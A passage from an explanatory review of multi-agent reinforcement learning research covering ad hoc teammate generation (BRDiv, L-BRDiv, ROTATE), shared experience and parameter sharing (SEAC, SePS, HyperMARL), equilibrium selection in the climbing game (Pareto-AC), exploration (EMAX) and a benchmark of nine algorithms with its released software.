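| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A learner should practise with a set of partners that includes one for each corner. That set has a BRDiv score of 156. But a set with two partners that go to corner A and two that go to corner B scores 200, so BRDiv selects the set with duplicates. A learner that trains with that set never practises going to corner C, and earns 6 instead of 8 with a partner that goes there. Weighting the difference terms by α doesn't help, since the scores become 36 + 120α and 40 + 160α, and the set with duplicates still scores higher for any positive α. LIPO, a similar method by Charakorn and colleagues,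 fails in the same way.

The paper's solution, L-BRDiv, turns the differences into constraints. It maximises the sum of the diagonal, but each partner must do better with its own response than with any other, and each response must do better with its own partner than with any other, by at least a small margin. With a margin of 0.5, the four-corner set passes, because 10 and 8 both exceed 6 by more than 0.5. Two partners that both go to corner A fail, because each earns 10 with either response. Once a pair meets the margin, making it more incompatible does not improve the objective.

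The algorithm enforces each constraint with its own weight, which rises while the policies violate the constraint and falls towards zero once they satisfy it. This also means the designer doesn't have to tune α.

Rahman and colleagues tested L-BRDiv in four games, with four runs each. Its learners did significantly better than those of BRDiv and LIPO in three of them, including foraging and the game above, where only L-BRDiv found all four corners. BRDiv was slightly ahead in the fourth, a version of Cooperative Reaching where agents in different corners earn nothing. In foraging, agents can collect the three items in six orders. L-BRDiv found five of these orders in three runs and four in the other run.

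These tests were somewhat easier for the methods because, in each game, the experimenters asked for exactly as many partners as there were responses to find (three, four, four and six). A designer working on a new task would rarely know that number.

### Partners that sabotage their teammates

BRDiv and L-BRDiv both favour partners that do worse with the wrong response, even when the difference between the partners is arbitrary. Suppose both partners go to the left item, but partner 1 lifts only if its teammate's first step was up, and partner 2 lifts only if that step was down. Their cross-play matrix and BRDiv score of 12 are the same as for one partner that goes left and one that goes right, but A can learn only two arbitrary signals from them.

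Researchers call this behaviour *self-sabotage*. It also makes training harder, because the learner gets no reward until it happens to give the right signal. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an example from the card game Hanabi, where generated partners deliberately played cards that could not legally score.

Papers disagree about whether a generator should exclude such partners. L-BRDiv doesn't try to, on the grounds that real teammates might behave this way. All three of its authors also worked on *ROTATE*, which argues that real teammates act in good faith towards the shared task. The later view fits the definition of ad hoc teamwork better, since a partner that refuses to lift because of an arbitrary signal isn't really pursuing a common objective.

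Wang and colleagues describe two earlier remedies. CoMeDi, by Sarkar and colleagues, uses *mixed play*, in which a mismatched pair starts the episode and a matched pair finishes it. If partner 1 has refused to cooperate after the wrong signal, it also loses reward with its own response. Lauffer and colleagues instead require every generated partner to be a best response to some other policy. Wang and colleagues object that a partner can meet this condition and still sabotage in situations the other policy never brings about.

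### Generating partners for the current learner

The methods described so far generate all the partners first and then train the learner. ROTATE alternates between the two, so that each new partner targets a weakness of the current learner. None of its authors listed Edinburgh as an affiliation; one was at Visa AI, one at NTU in Singapore, and the rest at Texas.

ROTATE searches for partners with high *regret*, which is the return a partner earns with its best response minus the return it earns with the current learner. If A always goes left, a partner that also goes left has a regret of 0 and one that goes right has a regret of 2. The generator therefore produces a partner that goes right, and A trains with it.

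Regret alone can favour incompetent partners. In a small game from the paper, a partner has two options. The first earns the team 5 whatever the learner does. The second earns 1 if the learner picks the right action and 0 otherwise. If the learner picks the right action half the time, the first option has a regret of 0 and the second has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the generator selects the second, although it always earns less. Adding the partner's return with its best response changes the scores to 5 and 1.5, and the generator selects the first.

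This still leaves room for sabotage, because a partner can do well with its own response from the start of an episode and refuse to cooperate with everyone else. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from the middle of episodes, including situations that arise only with the learner. It maximises

```
2 E[ V(BR) − V(learner) ] + λ_1 E_XP[ V(BR) ] + λ_2 E_SP[ V(BR) ]
```

V(BR) is the partner's return from a given situation onwards when it plays with its best response, and V(learner) is its return when it plays with the learner. E_XP averages over situations that arise with the learner, and E_SP averages over those that arise with the best response. The first average draws equally on both kinds of situation. The weights λ_1 and λ_2 set the importance of competence.

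Suppose A goes left without giving partner 1's signal. Partner 1 now won't lift for the rest of the episode, so even its best response would earn nothing, and V(BR) and the regret are both 0. A partner that has gone right could still earn 2 with a suitable teammate, so its V(BR) and regret are both 2. The two partners looked equally good from the start of the episode, but ROTATE now prefers the one that goes right.

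Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game where either agent can choose an action that ends the game and gives the team a penalty of 1. Partners that maximised regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to choose that action in over a third of the game's 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any of them.

Some regret is unavoidable. If two agents must choose between left and right at the same moment, A can't coordinate with both a partner that always goes left and one that always goes right. More practice partners help only if A has time to observe its current partner. ROTATE keeps all the partners it has generated and picks among them at random, partly so that training does not concentrate on partners with which A can never fully coordinate.

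### How the methods compare

Researchers in zero-shot coordination often build a population of partners more simply. Fictitious Co-Play, by Strouse and colleagues, trains many teams from different random starting points and saves copies of them during training. The early copies should be less skilled, so they might provide the weak partners that BRDiv lacks. But Rahman and colleagues point out that, in such methods, different starting points are not guaranteed to lead to different ways of cooperating.

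Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods in level-based foraging and five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. Each task had 9 to 13 unseen test partners. Some were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, some were trained with BRDiv and some followed hand-written rules. The table describes most of the methods.

| Method | How it generates partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
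| ROTATE | High regret for the current learner, with competence throughout the episode | Highest average return in five of the six tasks |
| CoMeDi | Incompatible partners, with mixed play | Best of the other methods; similar to ROTATE in two kitchens |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Separate training runs | Did especially well with test partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning |
| BRDiv | Incompatible partners, judged by the cross-play matrix | Comparatively weak |
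| PAIRED | High regret from the start of the episode | Comparatively weak |
| Minimax Return | Lowest possible return for the current learner | Best in one kitchen; worst of the other methods in foraging and another kitchen |

BRDiv's result was weak even though BRDiv generated some of the test partners, which should have helped it if anything. Minimax Return did badly in kitchens where the chefs need each other. It did best in one where each chef can complete the task alone, so a hostile partner does less harm.

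The best level of partner competence depended on the task. In foraging, higher values of λ_1 and λ_2 produced better learners. In one of the kitchens, intermediate values worked best, and the most cooperative partners were not the best to practise with. This is consistent with BRDiv's trouble in Simple Cooking, though one kitchen is limited evidence.

ROTATE takes a lot of computation because it trains every new partner and its best response from scratch. Wang and colleagues also have no theoretical explanation for why keeping partners competent mid-episode helps the learner.

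In further tests, ROTATE matched or outperformed the other methods with more than two agents, with limited vision, and in Overcooked with human proxies, programs that stand in for human players. The Overcooked result is encouraging for work with people, but a proxy may not adapt to an unfamiliar robot as a person would.

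## How can a whole team learn to cooperate?

The methods described so far train one agent to work with partners that somebody else controls. A company that owns all the robots in a warehouse can instead train the whole team together, so that each robot's policy fits the others'. But with many agents, training may take too long to be practical. The team may also settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone than another it could have reached.

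### Learning from a teammate's experience

Training is slowest when rewards are rare. Suppose two agents start at random places on a large grid and earn a reward only if they reach a goal at the same time. They may wander for thousands of steps before they first succeed. If agent A then arrives from the left and agent B from the right, and each learns only from its own experience, each learns only the route it took, although both routes would be useful to both agents.

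Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent learn from the whole team's experience. All three were at Edinburgh, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS. Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) gives each agent its own policy π and its own critic V. Agent i's policy minimises:

```
Loss_i = − log π_i(a_i | o_i) δ_i
         − λ Σ_k≠i w_k log π_i(a_k | o_k) δ_k

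δ_k = r_k + γ V_i(o′_k) − V_i(o_k)

w_k = π_i(a_k | o_k) / π_k(a_k | o_k)
```

The first line is ordinary actor-critic learning, where δ_i measures how much better a step turned out than agent i's critic predicted. The second line applies the same update to each teammate k's observations, actions and rewards, as if agent i had been in k's place. λ sets how much the teammates' experience counts. The experiments used λ = 1, and the results changed little over a wide range of values.

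The *importance weight* w_k corrects for the two agents choosing actions with different probabilities. Suppose B steps up from a certain square with probability 0.5, while A would do so with probability 0.25. That step appears twice as often in B's experience as it would in A's, so A gives it a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The critic's loss uses the same weights.

SEAC lets agents have different rewards, but they must have the same kinds of observations and actions. Its derivation also assumes that swapping two agents would swap their rewards, and that each agent's reward depends only on its own action. The last assumption is false whenever two agents must lift an item together, so the loss is only an approximation in the tasks that most need cooperation.

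SEAC was tested on ten tasks with rare rewards, with five training runs each. The table gives average final returns on six of them. In foraging, the return is the fraction of food collected. In the warehouse, it is the number of deliveries in 500 steps.

| Task | Separate learning | One shared policy | SEAC | QMIX | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, three predators | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
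| StarCraft, three marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Foraging, 15-by-15 grid, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Foraging, 8-by-8 grid, two agents, every item needs both | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 10-by-11 grid, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 10-by-20 grid, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

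SEAC's advantage over separate learning and a single shared policy grew as rewards became rarer. SEAC also needed up to 70% fewer training steps. MADDPG matched SEAC in predator-prey, and QMIX averaged higher in the cooperative foraging task, though its results varied widely between runs. No method learned to win the StarCraft battle, where SEAC's marines learned to run away. ROMA, a method that assigns roles to agents, averaged no more than 0.04 on any of these six tasks.

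QMIX and ROMA require all agents to receive the same reward, so in tasks with individual rewards the experimenters gave every agent the team's total. This may have made learning harder, but it probably doesn't explain all the zero scores in the warehouse, because agents that learned separately still succeeded with the total reward in the easiest warehouse task.

Christianos and colleagues think SEAC did well mainly because its agents improved at similar rates. When warehouse robots learned separately, one that got ahead could deliver all the requested shelves and leave the others with few successes to learn from. SEAC's importance weights mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, which suggests that the agents learned similar but not identical policies. A team with a single shared policy can't develop such differences. A version of experience sharing for Q-learning was less effective. It raised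 returns significantly in a foraging task, but in a warehouse task it only made the results less variable.

Sharing experience added at most 3.9% to the running time, but none of these teams had more than four agents. Each agent has its own networks and trains them on every agent's experience, so a team of four makes 16 sets of updates at each step, and a team of 200 would make 40,000.

### Sharing networks within groups

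*Parameter sharing* avoids this by using one network, or parts of one, for several agents, so every agent's experience trains the same parameters. But, as with POAM's learners, agents with the same observations follow the same policy, even if they have different jobs. Programmers often add each agent's number to the network's input so it can learn a different behaviour for each agent.

In practice, sharing one network among agents that need to behave differently often fails. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found this with a simple task in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*. Agents had to move to the landmark of their own colour, but couldn't see any agent's colour. Agents with separate networks learned this easily because each one always had the same colour. When ten agents shared one network, returns fell sharply with as few as three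 colours, even when the network was given each agent's number. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours didn't solve the problem, so the likely cause is interference, where an update that helps red agents spoils what the network has learned for blue ones.

Researchers at Edinburgh proposed having each group of similar agents share one network. In a restaurant run by robots, for example, the cooks could share what they learn about chopping without interfering with what the waiters learn.

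Selective parameter sharing (SePS) forms the groups before reinforcement learning begins. The agents first act at random while a program records what happens. An encoder then turns each agent's number into a short vector z. A decoder predicts the agent's next observation and reward from z and its current observation and action. The two networks form a variational autoencoder, like those that Papoudakis and Albrecht used to model opponents.

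If a red agent and a blue agent stand on the same square and both step towards the red landmark, the red agent's reward rises and the blue agent's falls. The decoder can predict both rewards only if the agents' vectors differ, because the vector z is its only information about which agent is acting. Two red agents would get the same reward, so their vectors can be similar. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the vectors.

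The designer doesn't need to know the number of groups. In these tasks, a standard measure of cluster separation reliably led to the grouping an expert would choose. In a warehouse test, asking for too many groups did little harm, but asking for too few lowered returns.

The table shows the highest average returns on five of the twelve tasks. Returns in the landmark tasks are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

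| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with agent numbers | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 30 agents, five colours | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Landmarks, 200 agents, four colours | Not feasible | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, two colours | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft (the map "MMM2"), ten units of three kinds | 72.3 | 128.8 | 168.4 | 179.5 |

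In the landmark tasks, SePS earned about as much as separate networks, but with 30 agents it took little more than half the training time. In the warehouse, SePS earned more than separate networks, which learned almost nothing because rewards there are so rare. In StarCraft, the gap between SePS and one network with agent numbers was smaller than the variation between runs.

A later test by other researchers was less favourable to SePS. In *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), SePS did better than a single network without agent numbers on one StarCraft map, and the same or worse on three others. On one of those three, MMM2, SePS had clearly outperformed the same kind of network in the Edinburgh experiments. The benefit of grouping may therefore depend on the rest of the training set-up.

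SePS also can't separate agents that have the same abilities and rewards but need different roles. In the game where a team wins if exactly one of three agents chooses 1, it would put all three in the same group. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest repeating the grouping once the agents have learned something.

### Generating a network for each agent

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for fixed groups. It appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and lists Kale-ab Tessera and Amos Storkey at Edinburgh, Arrasy Rahman at Texas and Albrecht at DeepFlow in London.

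They began by studying why agent numbers don't solve the problem. In one small game, agents earn more for choosing different actions. In another, they earn more for all choosing the same one. The average rewards with 16 agents were:

| | Different actions | Same action |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| One network | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| One network with agent numbers | 0.13 | 0.55 |

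Giving the network each agent's number as an input helped a little in the first game and hurt in the second. In the first game, the network did better with the number alone than with both the number and observations. This is because of the *gradients*, the directions in which each agent's experience pushes the network's parameters. Different agents' gradients pointed partly in opposite directions when the network received both inputs, but were nearly independent when it received only the number.

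Most tasks can't be solved without observations, so HyperMARL keeps the two kinds of input apart. A *hypernetwork*, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network, receives only a description e of the agent. It outputs that agent's policy parameters θ. The resulting policy then receives only the agent's observations:

```
θ_i = h(e_i ; ψ)

∇J(ψ) = Σ_i [ ∂h(e_i ; ψ) / ∂ψ ] Z_i

Z_i = E[ A ∇ log π(a_i | history_i ; θ_i) ]
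```

Here ψ is the hypernetwork's parameters, the only ones training adjusts, and J is the team's expected return. A is how much better the team's actions were than the critic predicted. Z_i is the direction in which agent i's experience would change its policy. HyperMARL first averages over each agent's experience separately, then combines the results across agents using a factor that depends on each agent's identity.

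In the simplest version, each agent's parameters are the sum of a shared part b and an individual part w_i. Suppose each policy has a single parameter, with b = 1, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.2, so that θ₁ = 1.2 and θ₂ = 0.8, and each agent's experience produces an update of 0.1 up or down. If the first agent's update is up and the second's is down, the changes to b cancel out, but w₁ rises to 0.3 and w₂ falls to −0.3, so the policies move apart to 1.3 and 0.7. If both updates are up, b rises by 0.2 and each individual part by 0.1, so the policies rise together to 1.5 and 1.1. The agents can therefore specialise or stay alike, depending on the task. A more flexible version learns the descriptions e and passes them through a hidden layer.

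Before HyperMARL, QMIX had used a hypernetwork to combine agents' values, and MAVEN was the first to generate part of the agents' own networks with one, according to *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025). HyperMARL's contribution is to generate these networks from each agent's identity alone, which keeps the gradients separate.

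Tessera and colleagues compared HyperMARL with six alternatives, including SePS, across 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents. They ran the alternatives with their original code and settings, on tasks those settings had been tuned for. In Dispersion, where four agents must spread out to different targets, HyperMARL matched separate networks in returns and diversity of behaviour, while a single network given agent numbers did poorly. In simulated robots whose joints are separate agents, HyperMARL had the highest score in three of four scenarios. One was a humanoid with 17 agents, which no other method with a shared policy network learned to control stably. HyperMARL also did about as well as ordinary network sharing in StarCraft-like battles that call for similar behaviour.

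When the researchers also fed observations into the hypernetwork, returns fell in both tasks they checked. This is good evidence that the separation matters, not just the network's larger size.

The main drawback of the hypernetwork is its size, because it has to output every parameter of a policy. If each policy has 10,000 parameters and the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 64 units, the output layer alone needs about 650,000 parameters, while thirty separate policies would need only 300,000 in total. Tessera and colleagues suggest more compact hypernetworks.

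### The climbing game

Faster learning doesn't help if the team learns the wrong thing. In the *climbing game*, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, two agents each choose one of three actions at the same moment and both receive the reward shown:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

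The best outcome is for both to play 1. But early in training, B chooses more or less at random, so A's actions are worth the average of each row:

```
Action 1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
Action 2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
Action 3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3   ≈  1.7
```

A learns to play 3. B's column averages are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so B also learns to play 3, and each gets 5. Once B plays 3 reliably, A can do better by playing 2, which gives 6. B then does better by playing 2, which gives 7. The pair is now at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Either agent would lose 37 by switching to action 1 alone, so they never reach 11.

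More experience of the same kind would only make A more certain that action 1 is bad. If B divides its other choices equally between 2 and 3, action 1 is A's best choice only when B plays 1 more than about 61% of the time. The Edinburgh group had already compared standard algorithms and found that many of them miss the best outcome in this game.

Algorithms that learn a value for the whole team can make the same mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested QMIX on a similar game. Both agents receive 8 if both play 1, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of the best outcome as −7.76 instead of 8. It can only combine the agents' individual values so that raising one never lowers the total, which makes it hard to represent an action that is excellent with one partner action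 and terrible with the others. Most of the paper's authors were at universities in Chengdu and Albrecht was at Nanyang Technological University, so this is not Edinburgh work.

### Assuming that teammates will choose what is best

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed what each agent assumes about its teammates. The work was done entirely at Edinburgh and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Instead of averaging over what B currently does, A values each of its own actions as if B will respond in the way that is best for A:

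```
Loss_i = − E[ log π_i(a_i | o_i) ( Q(s, a_i, a⁺) − V(s) ) ]

a⁺ = the teammates' actions that maximise Q(s, a_i, a⁺)
```

In the climbing game, A's three actions are now worth the highest number in each row: 11, 7 and 5. B's are worth the highest number in each column: 11, 7 and 6. Both agents learn to play action 1, however unreliable the other is at first. The critic Q needs every agent's action and the full state s, but only during training.

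The assumption is reasonable in *no-conflict games*, where the joint policies that are best for one agent are also best for all the others. Every game with a single shared reward is a no-conflict game. The foraging round with one large item and two small ones is too, because both agents do best by meeting in the middle, even though their rewards can differ. With Pareto Actor-Critic (Pareto-AC), A would value the large item at 2 and the small one at 1 from the start, so it wouldn't give up on the large item just because B rarely reached it early in training.

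When interests differ, each agent may expect the others to do something they have no reason to do. Suppose two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same item. The left item is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and the right item is the reverse. A goes left, assuming B will follow, and B goes right, assuming A will, so both get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example of a social dilemma, the same reasoning would lead each player to defect in the hope that the other cooperates.

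The method depends on training the partners together, even when they share a goal. If A has learned to play 1 in the climbing game and meets a stranger that plays 2, both receive −30.

The assumption also doesn't determine what agents should do when several outcomes are equally good. In the *penalty game*, two combinations of actions give a reward of 10, but mixing them gives a penalty of 100. Friends Q-learning, an older method that makes the same optimistic assumption, sometimes received this penalty because each agent aimed for a different combination. Pareto-AC avoided it in the experiments. Christianos and colleagues credit its policy network, but this explanation seems incomplete, since the loss gives both good actions the same value.

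### How well Pareto Actor-Critic worked

The main comparison was between Pareto-AC and seven other algorithms in six games, with five runs each. Pareto-AC was the only method that reached a best outcome in the penalty game and in the climbing game with both two and three agents.

The other three games were played on grids. In Boulder Push, two agents had to push a boulder to the edge of an 8-by-8 grid. Each successful push earned 0.1, and pushing alone brought a penalty of 0.1. Pareto-AC earned the most, but its returns were negative for the first half of training, apparently because its agents kept trying to push together despite the penalties. In foraging, collecting the single item earned 1, and every agent lost 0.6 for each failed attempt. With two agents, only Pareto-AC and its graph-based version scored significantly above zero. With three agents, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum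 of 1, while the graph-based version and MAPPO, a widely used actor-critic method, reached about 0.6. Friends Q-learning also scored above zero.

The authors tested games with different rewards for each agent, using all 21 distinct no-conflict games with two agents, two actions each and strictly ranked outcomes. Pareto-AC and Friends Q-learning solved every game in every run, while two simpler algorithms did not consistently solve three of the games. The difference is small because 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium. The three difficult games have the same structure as the *stag hunt*, in which hunting together earns the highest reward but hunting alone earns nothing.

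Optimism also makes the critic less accurate. Its learning target uses the highest estimated value over the teammates' actions, so it tends to pick estimates that are too high by chance. Pareto-AC reduces this problem by adding up the rewards from several real steps before it uses an estimate. In two-agent foraging, a version that used only one real step overestimated its returns and earned significantly less than versions with two, five and ten steps, which all came close to the maximum. Using real rewards doesn't strictly fit the theory, because they depend on what teammates actually did, but the researchers found it necessary.

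### What happens in larger teams

Pareto-AC checks every combination of the teammates' actions to find the best one. With five actions per agent, that means 25 combinations in a team of three and nearly two million in a team of ten.

The graph-based version, PACDCG, splits Q into a term for each agent and a term for each pair of agents, as GPL does. The agents' nodes in the graph then exchange messages to find a good joint action without checking every one. For ten agents with five actions each, a round of messages takes on the order of 3,400 operations, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check almost ten million joint actions. PACDCG works only when all agents receive the same reward.

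It reached the best outcome in the two-agent climbing game but not in the three-agent one. GPL's pair terms have the same weakness. In Boulder Push it earned only slightly more than zero, because the agents often failed to coordinate.

PACDCG also learned two StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents, but so did other algorithms, and neither task penalises failed cooperation the way the climbing game does. PACDCG can therefore run with larger teams, but these tests do not show whether it can lead them away from a bad equilibrium.

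Reducing computation alone wouldn't be enough for a team to learn to cooperate. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents on a 20-by-20 grid could have as many as 10²⁶ states. If only a few joint actions in a few states lead to success, the team may never try them, and a critic can't learn the value of an outcome the team has never reached.

### Choosing what to explore

Another approach is to make the agents try promising joint actions more often. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called EMAX. Lukas Schäfer and Albrecht were at Edinburgh, and the other four authors were at universities in London and at Carnegie Mellon. The paper appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2025.

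Many algorithms explore by occasionally choosing a random action. If two agents must lift a heavy item together, both have to stand next to it and pick "lift" by chance at the same moment. EMAX instead looks for actions whose rewards depend on what the others do. Each agent trains several value networks, usually five, and explores by choosing the action with the highest

```
average estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates
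```

where β sets how strongly the agent favours uncertain actions. Suppose the five networks all value walking at 0.4, but value lifting at 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Walking has an average of 0.4 and no spread. Lifting has an average of only 0.3, but a standard deviation of 0.4. With β = 1, lifting scores 0.7 and the agent tries it. The networks soon agree about walking, because its result doesn't depend on the partner. They keep disagreeing about lifting until the agents either always succeed or always fail.

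EMAX also computes learning targets from the average of these networks, which makes training more stable. After training, the networks choose the agent's action by majority vote. In the example, three of the five networks prefer walking, so the trained agent would walk, although it would have tried lifting during training.

Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX to three existing algorithms and tested them on 21 tasks in four environments. EMAX improved learning speed and final returns by an average of 60% for independent Q-learning, 47% for VDN (which adds up the agents' individual values) and 539% for QMIX. The QMIX figure may exaggerate the improvement, because a percentage gain can become very large if the original algorithm earned almost nothing on some tasks. They also report that agents became more likely to choose cooperative actions during exploration, which supports the explanation for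 the gains.

EMAX doesn't need a list of joint actions, so it avoids Pareto-AC's exponential growth in computation, but it has to train five networks for each agent. It also steers agents less strongly towards the best outcome. In the climbing game, the rewards for actions 1 and 2 both vary widely with the partner's choice, so A couldn't tell from disagreement alone that action 1 is the better risk.

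Zhang and colleagues offer a way to direct exploration that needs less computation. They show that learning weights each joint action by how often the agents try it. Suppose both agents in the climbing game have settled on action 2 and choose at random 10% of the time. Each plays action 1 in one round out of 30, so both play it together in only one out of 900. When A plays action 1, its partner almost always plays 2, so A's estimate of action 1's value stays low.

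Their method gives each agent a second value network, which changes its estimate for an action only when a new return is higher. One success at 11 would raise its estimate for action 1, and later failures wouldn't lower it. The agents use this network only to choose what to explore, and learn their actual policies with VDN or QMIX as before. In matrix games, predator-prey and StarCraft, the method reached higher final returns and learned faster than VDN or QMIX alone. If rewards are partly random, however, agents could keep exploring an action that gave a high return once by luck, because its estimate never falls.

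## Which team-learning algorithms work best, and how reliable are the comparisons?

The inventors of SEAC, Pareto-AC and EMAX tested their methods on tasks they chose themselves. Such tests can show that an idea helps, but they are a poor guide to choosing an algorithm for a new problem, because each paper compares against different algorithms and uses different tasks and settings. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine standard algorithms under common rules. All four authors were at Edinburgh, and the final version appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. The comparison did not include the group's own methods, such as SEAC.

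| Class | Algorithms | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | IQL, IA2C, IPPO | Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment |
| Centralised policy gradients | MADDPG, COMA, MAA2C, MAPPO | Each agent acts on its own observations, but in training its critic has information about the whole team |
| Value decomposition | VDN, QMIX | The agents learn one value for the team's joint action, made up of a separate value for each agent |

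MAA2C and MAPPO are versions of IA2C and IPPO, respectively, with a critic that sees the full state. COMA estimates how much each agent contributed. In the original foraging round, A and B earn 4 in total if A joins B at the large item, and 1 if A takes its small item instead. If A does each half the time, the expected total is 2.5, so COMA credits A's decision to join B with 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

The 25 tasks were the climbing game, five versions of the penalty game, four tasks with moving particles, five StarCraft battles, seven foraging tasks and three tasks in a simulated warehouse. Teams had two to ten agents, and all agents received the same reward.

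Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each environment. They tried every combination of settings on one task in each environment, with three runs per combination, and used the best one for that environment's other tasks. The final results come from five runs per task. Excluding tuning, the experiments took 138,916 hours of processor time, or almost 16 years on a single core.

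IQL, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX store old experience and reuse it, while the other five algorithms learn only from fresh experience. The researchers gave those five ten times as many training steps, which matters for the results. In StarCraft and the warehouse, for example, they got 40 million steps instead of 4 million. The researchers consider the difference fair because learning from fresh experience takes more steps but not necessarily more time.

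### What the benchmark found

The table shows the highest average returns on six of the tasks, with all agents sharing one network. In Speaker-Listener, a navigation task that requires communication, returns closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Speaker-Listener | StarCraft, "MMM2" | StarCraft, three units against five | Foraging, 15-by-15 grid, four agents | Warehouse, two robots | Warehouse, four robots |
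|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | −18.36 | 13.69 | 21.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| IA2C | −12.60 | 10.70 | 4.42 | 0.93 | 8.18 | 26.34 |
| IPPO | −13.10 | 11.37 | 19.36 | 0.67 | 20.22 | 31.82 |
| MADDPG | −13.56 | 3.96 | 5.99 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| COMA | −30.40 | 6.95 | 3.23 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| MAA2C | −10.71 | 10.37 | 6.68 | 0.95 | 8.38 | 32.50 |
| MAPPO | −10.68 | 17.78 | 18.17 | 0.70 | 21.16 | 49.42 |
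| VDN | −15.95 | 18.49 | 19.03 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| QMIX | −11.56 | 18.40 | 16.04 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

MAPPO did well almost everywhere. COMA and MADDPG were usually among the worst. VDN and QMIX did well in StarCraft but badly in the larger foraging tasks. On 15-by-15 grids, they collected at most 38% of the food, while MAA2C collected at least 87%. In the penalty game, all nine algorithms learned to take a safe reward of 2 per round instead of 10 whenever the penalty was 25 or more. Pareto-AC later solved this problem.

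Sharing one network among all agents raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games. It helped most where rewards were rare.

The strong performance of independent learning attracted the most attention. In all seven foraging tasks, IA2C's return was either the best or not significantly different from the best, although researchers often assume that non-stationarity makes independent learning inferior. In most of these tasks the agents could see the whole grid, so a centralised critic had no extra information. An agent can also do fairly well by walking to the nearest food and trying to lift it, especially when others are close.

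Independent learning did worse when agents needed information they couldn't see. Each warehouse robot sees only a 3-by-3 area. Two robots rarely block each other in the narrow aisles, and IPPO's return was nearly as high as MAPPO's. With four robots, which often get stuck, MAPPO's return was over 50% higher. IQL had the further problem of learning from stored experience in which teammates behave as they did earlier in training. It still had the highest return of all nine algorithms in one StarCraft battle.

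### When rewards are rare

A warehouse robot receives no reward until it has found a requested shelf, picked it up and delivered it. Five of the nine algorithms learned almost nothing on this task. The four that succeeded (IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO) all use a critic that estimates the value of a situation, while the five that failed estimate the value of actions. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that the larger networks needed to value joint actions require more frequent rewards. They also conclude that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards, since there is little to divide among the agents when the team's reward is nearly always zero.

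This conclusion is less certain because four of the five algorithms that failed had only a tenth as many training steps in which to find a reward. COMA failed despite having the full 40 million, so the number of steps can't be the only cause, but the experiment doesn't show how VDN and QMIX would have done with equal training.

### The software released with the study

The researchers released their code as EPyMARL. It extends PyMARL, which the creators of the StarCraft tasks had published with four of the algorithms. EPyMARL added the other five and let users choose whether agents share a network. It also allows agents to have observations of different lengths, which PyMARL did not.

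They also released level-based foraging and the multi-robot warehouse (RWARE) as separate packages. In level-based foraging, users can change the grid size, how far agents see, and whether every item needs the whole team. In RWARE, robots drive forward, turn, and pick up or put down shelves. They must return each shelf after delivering it.

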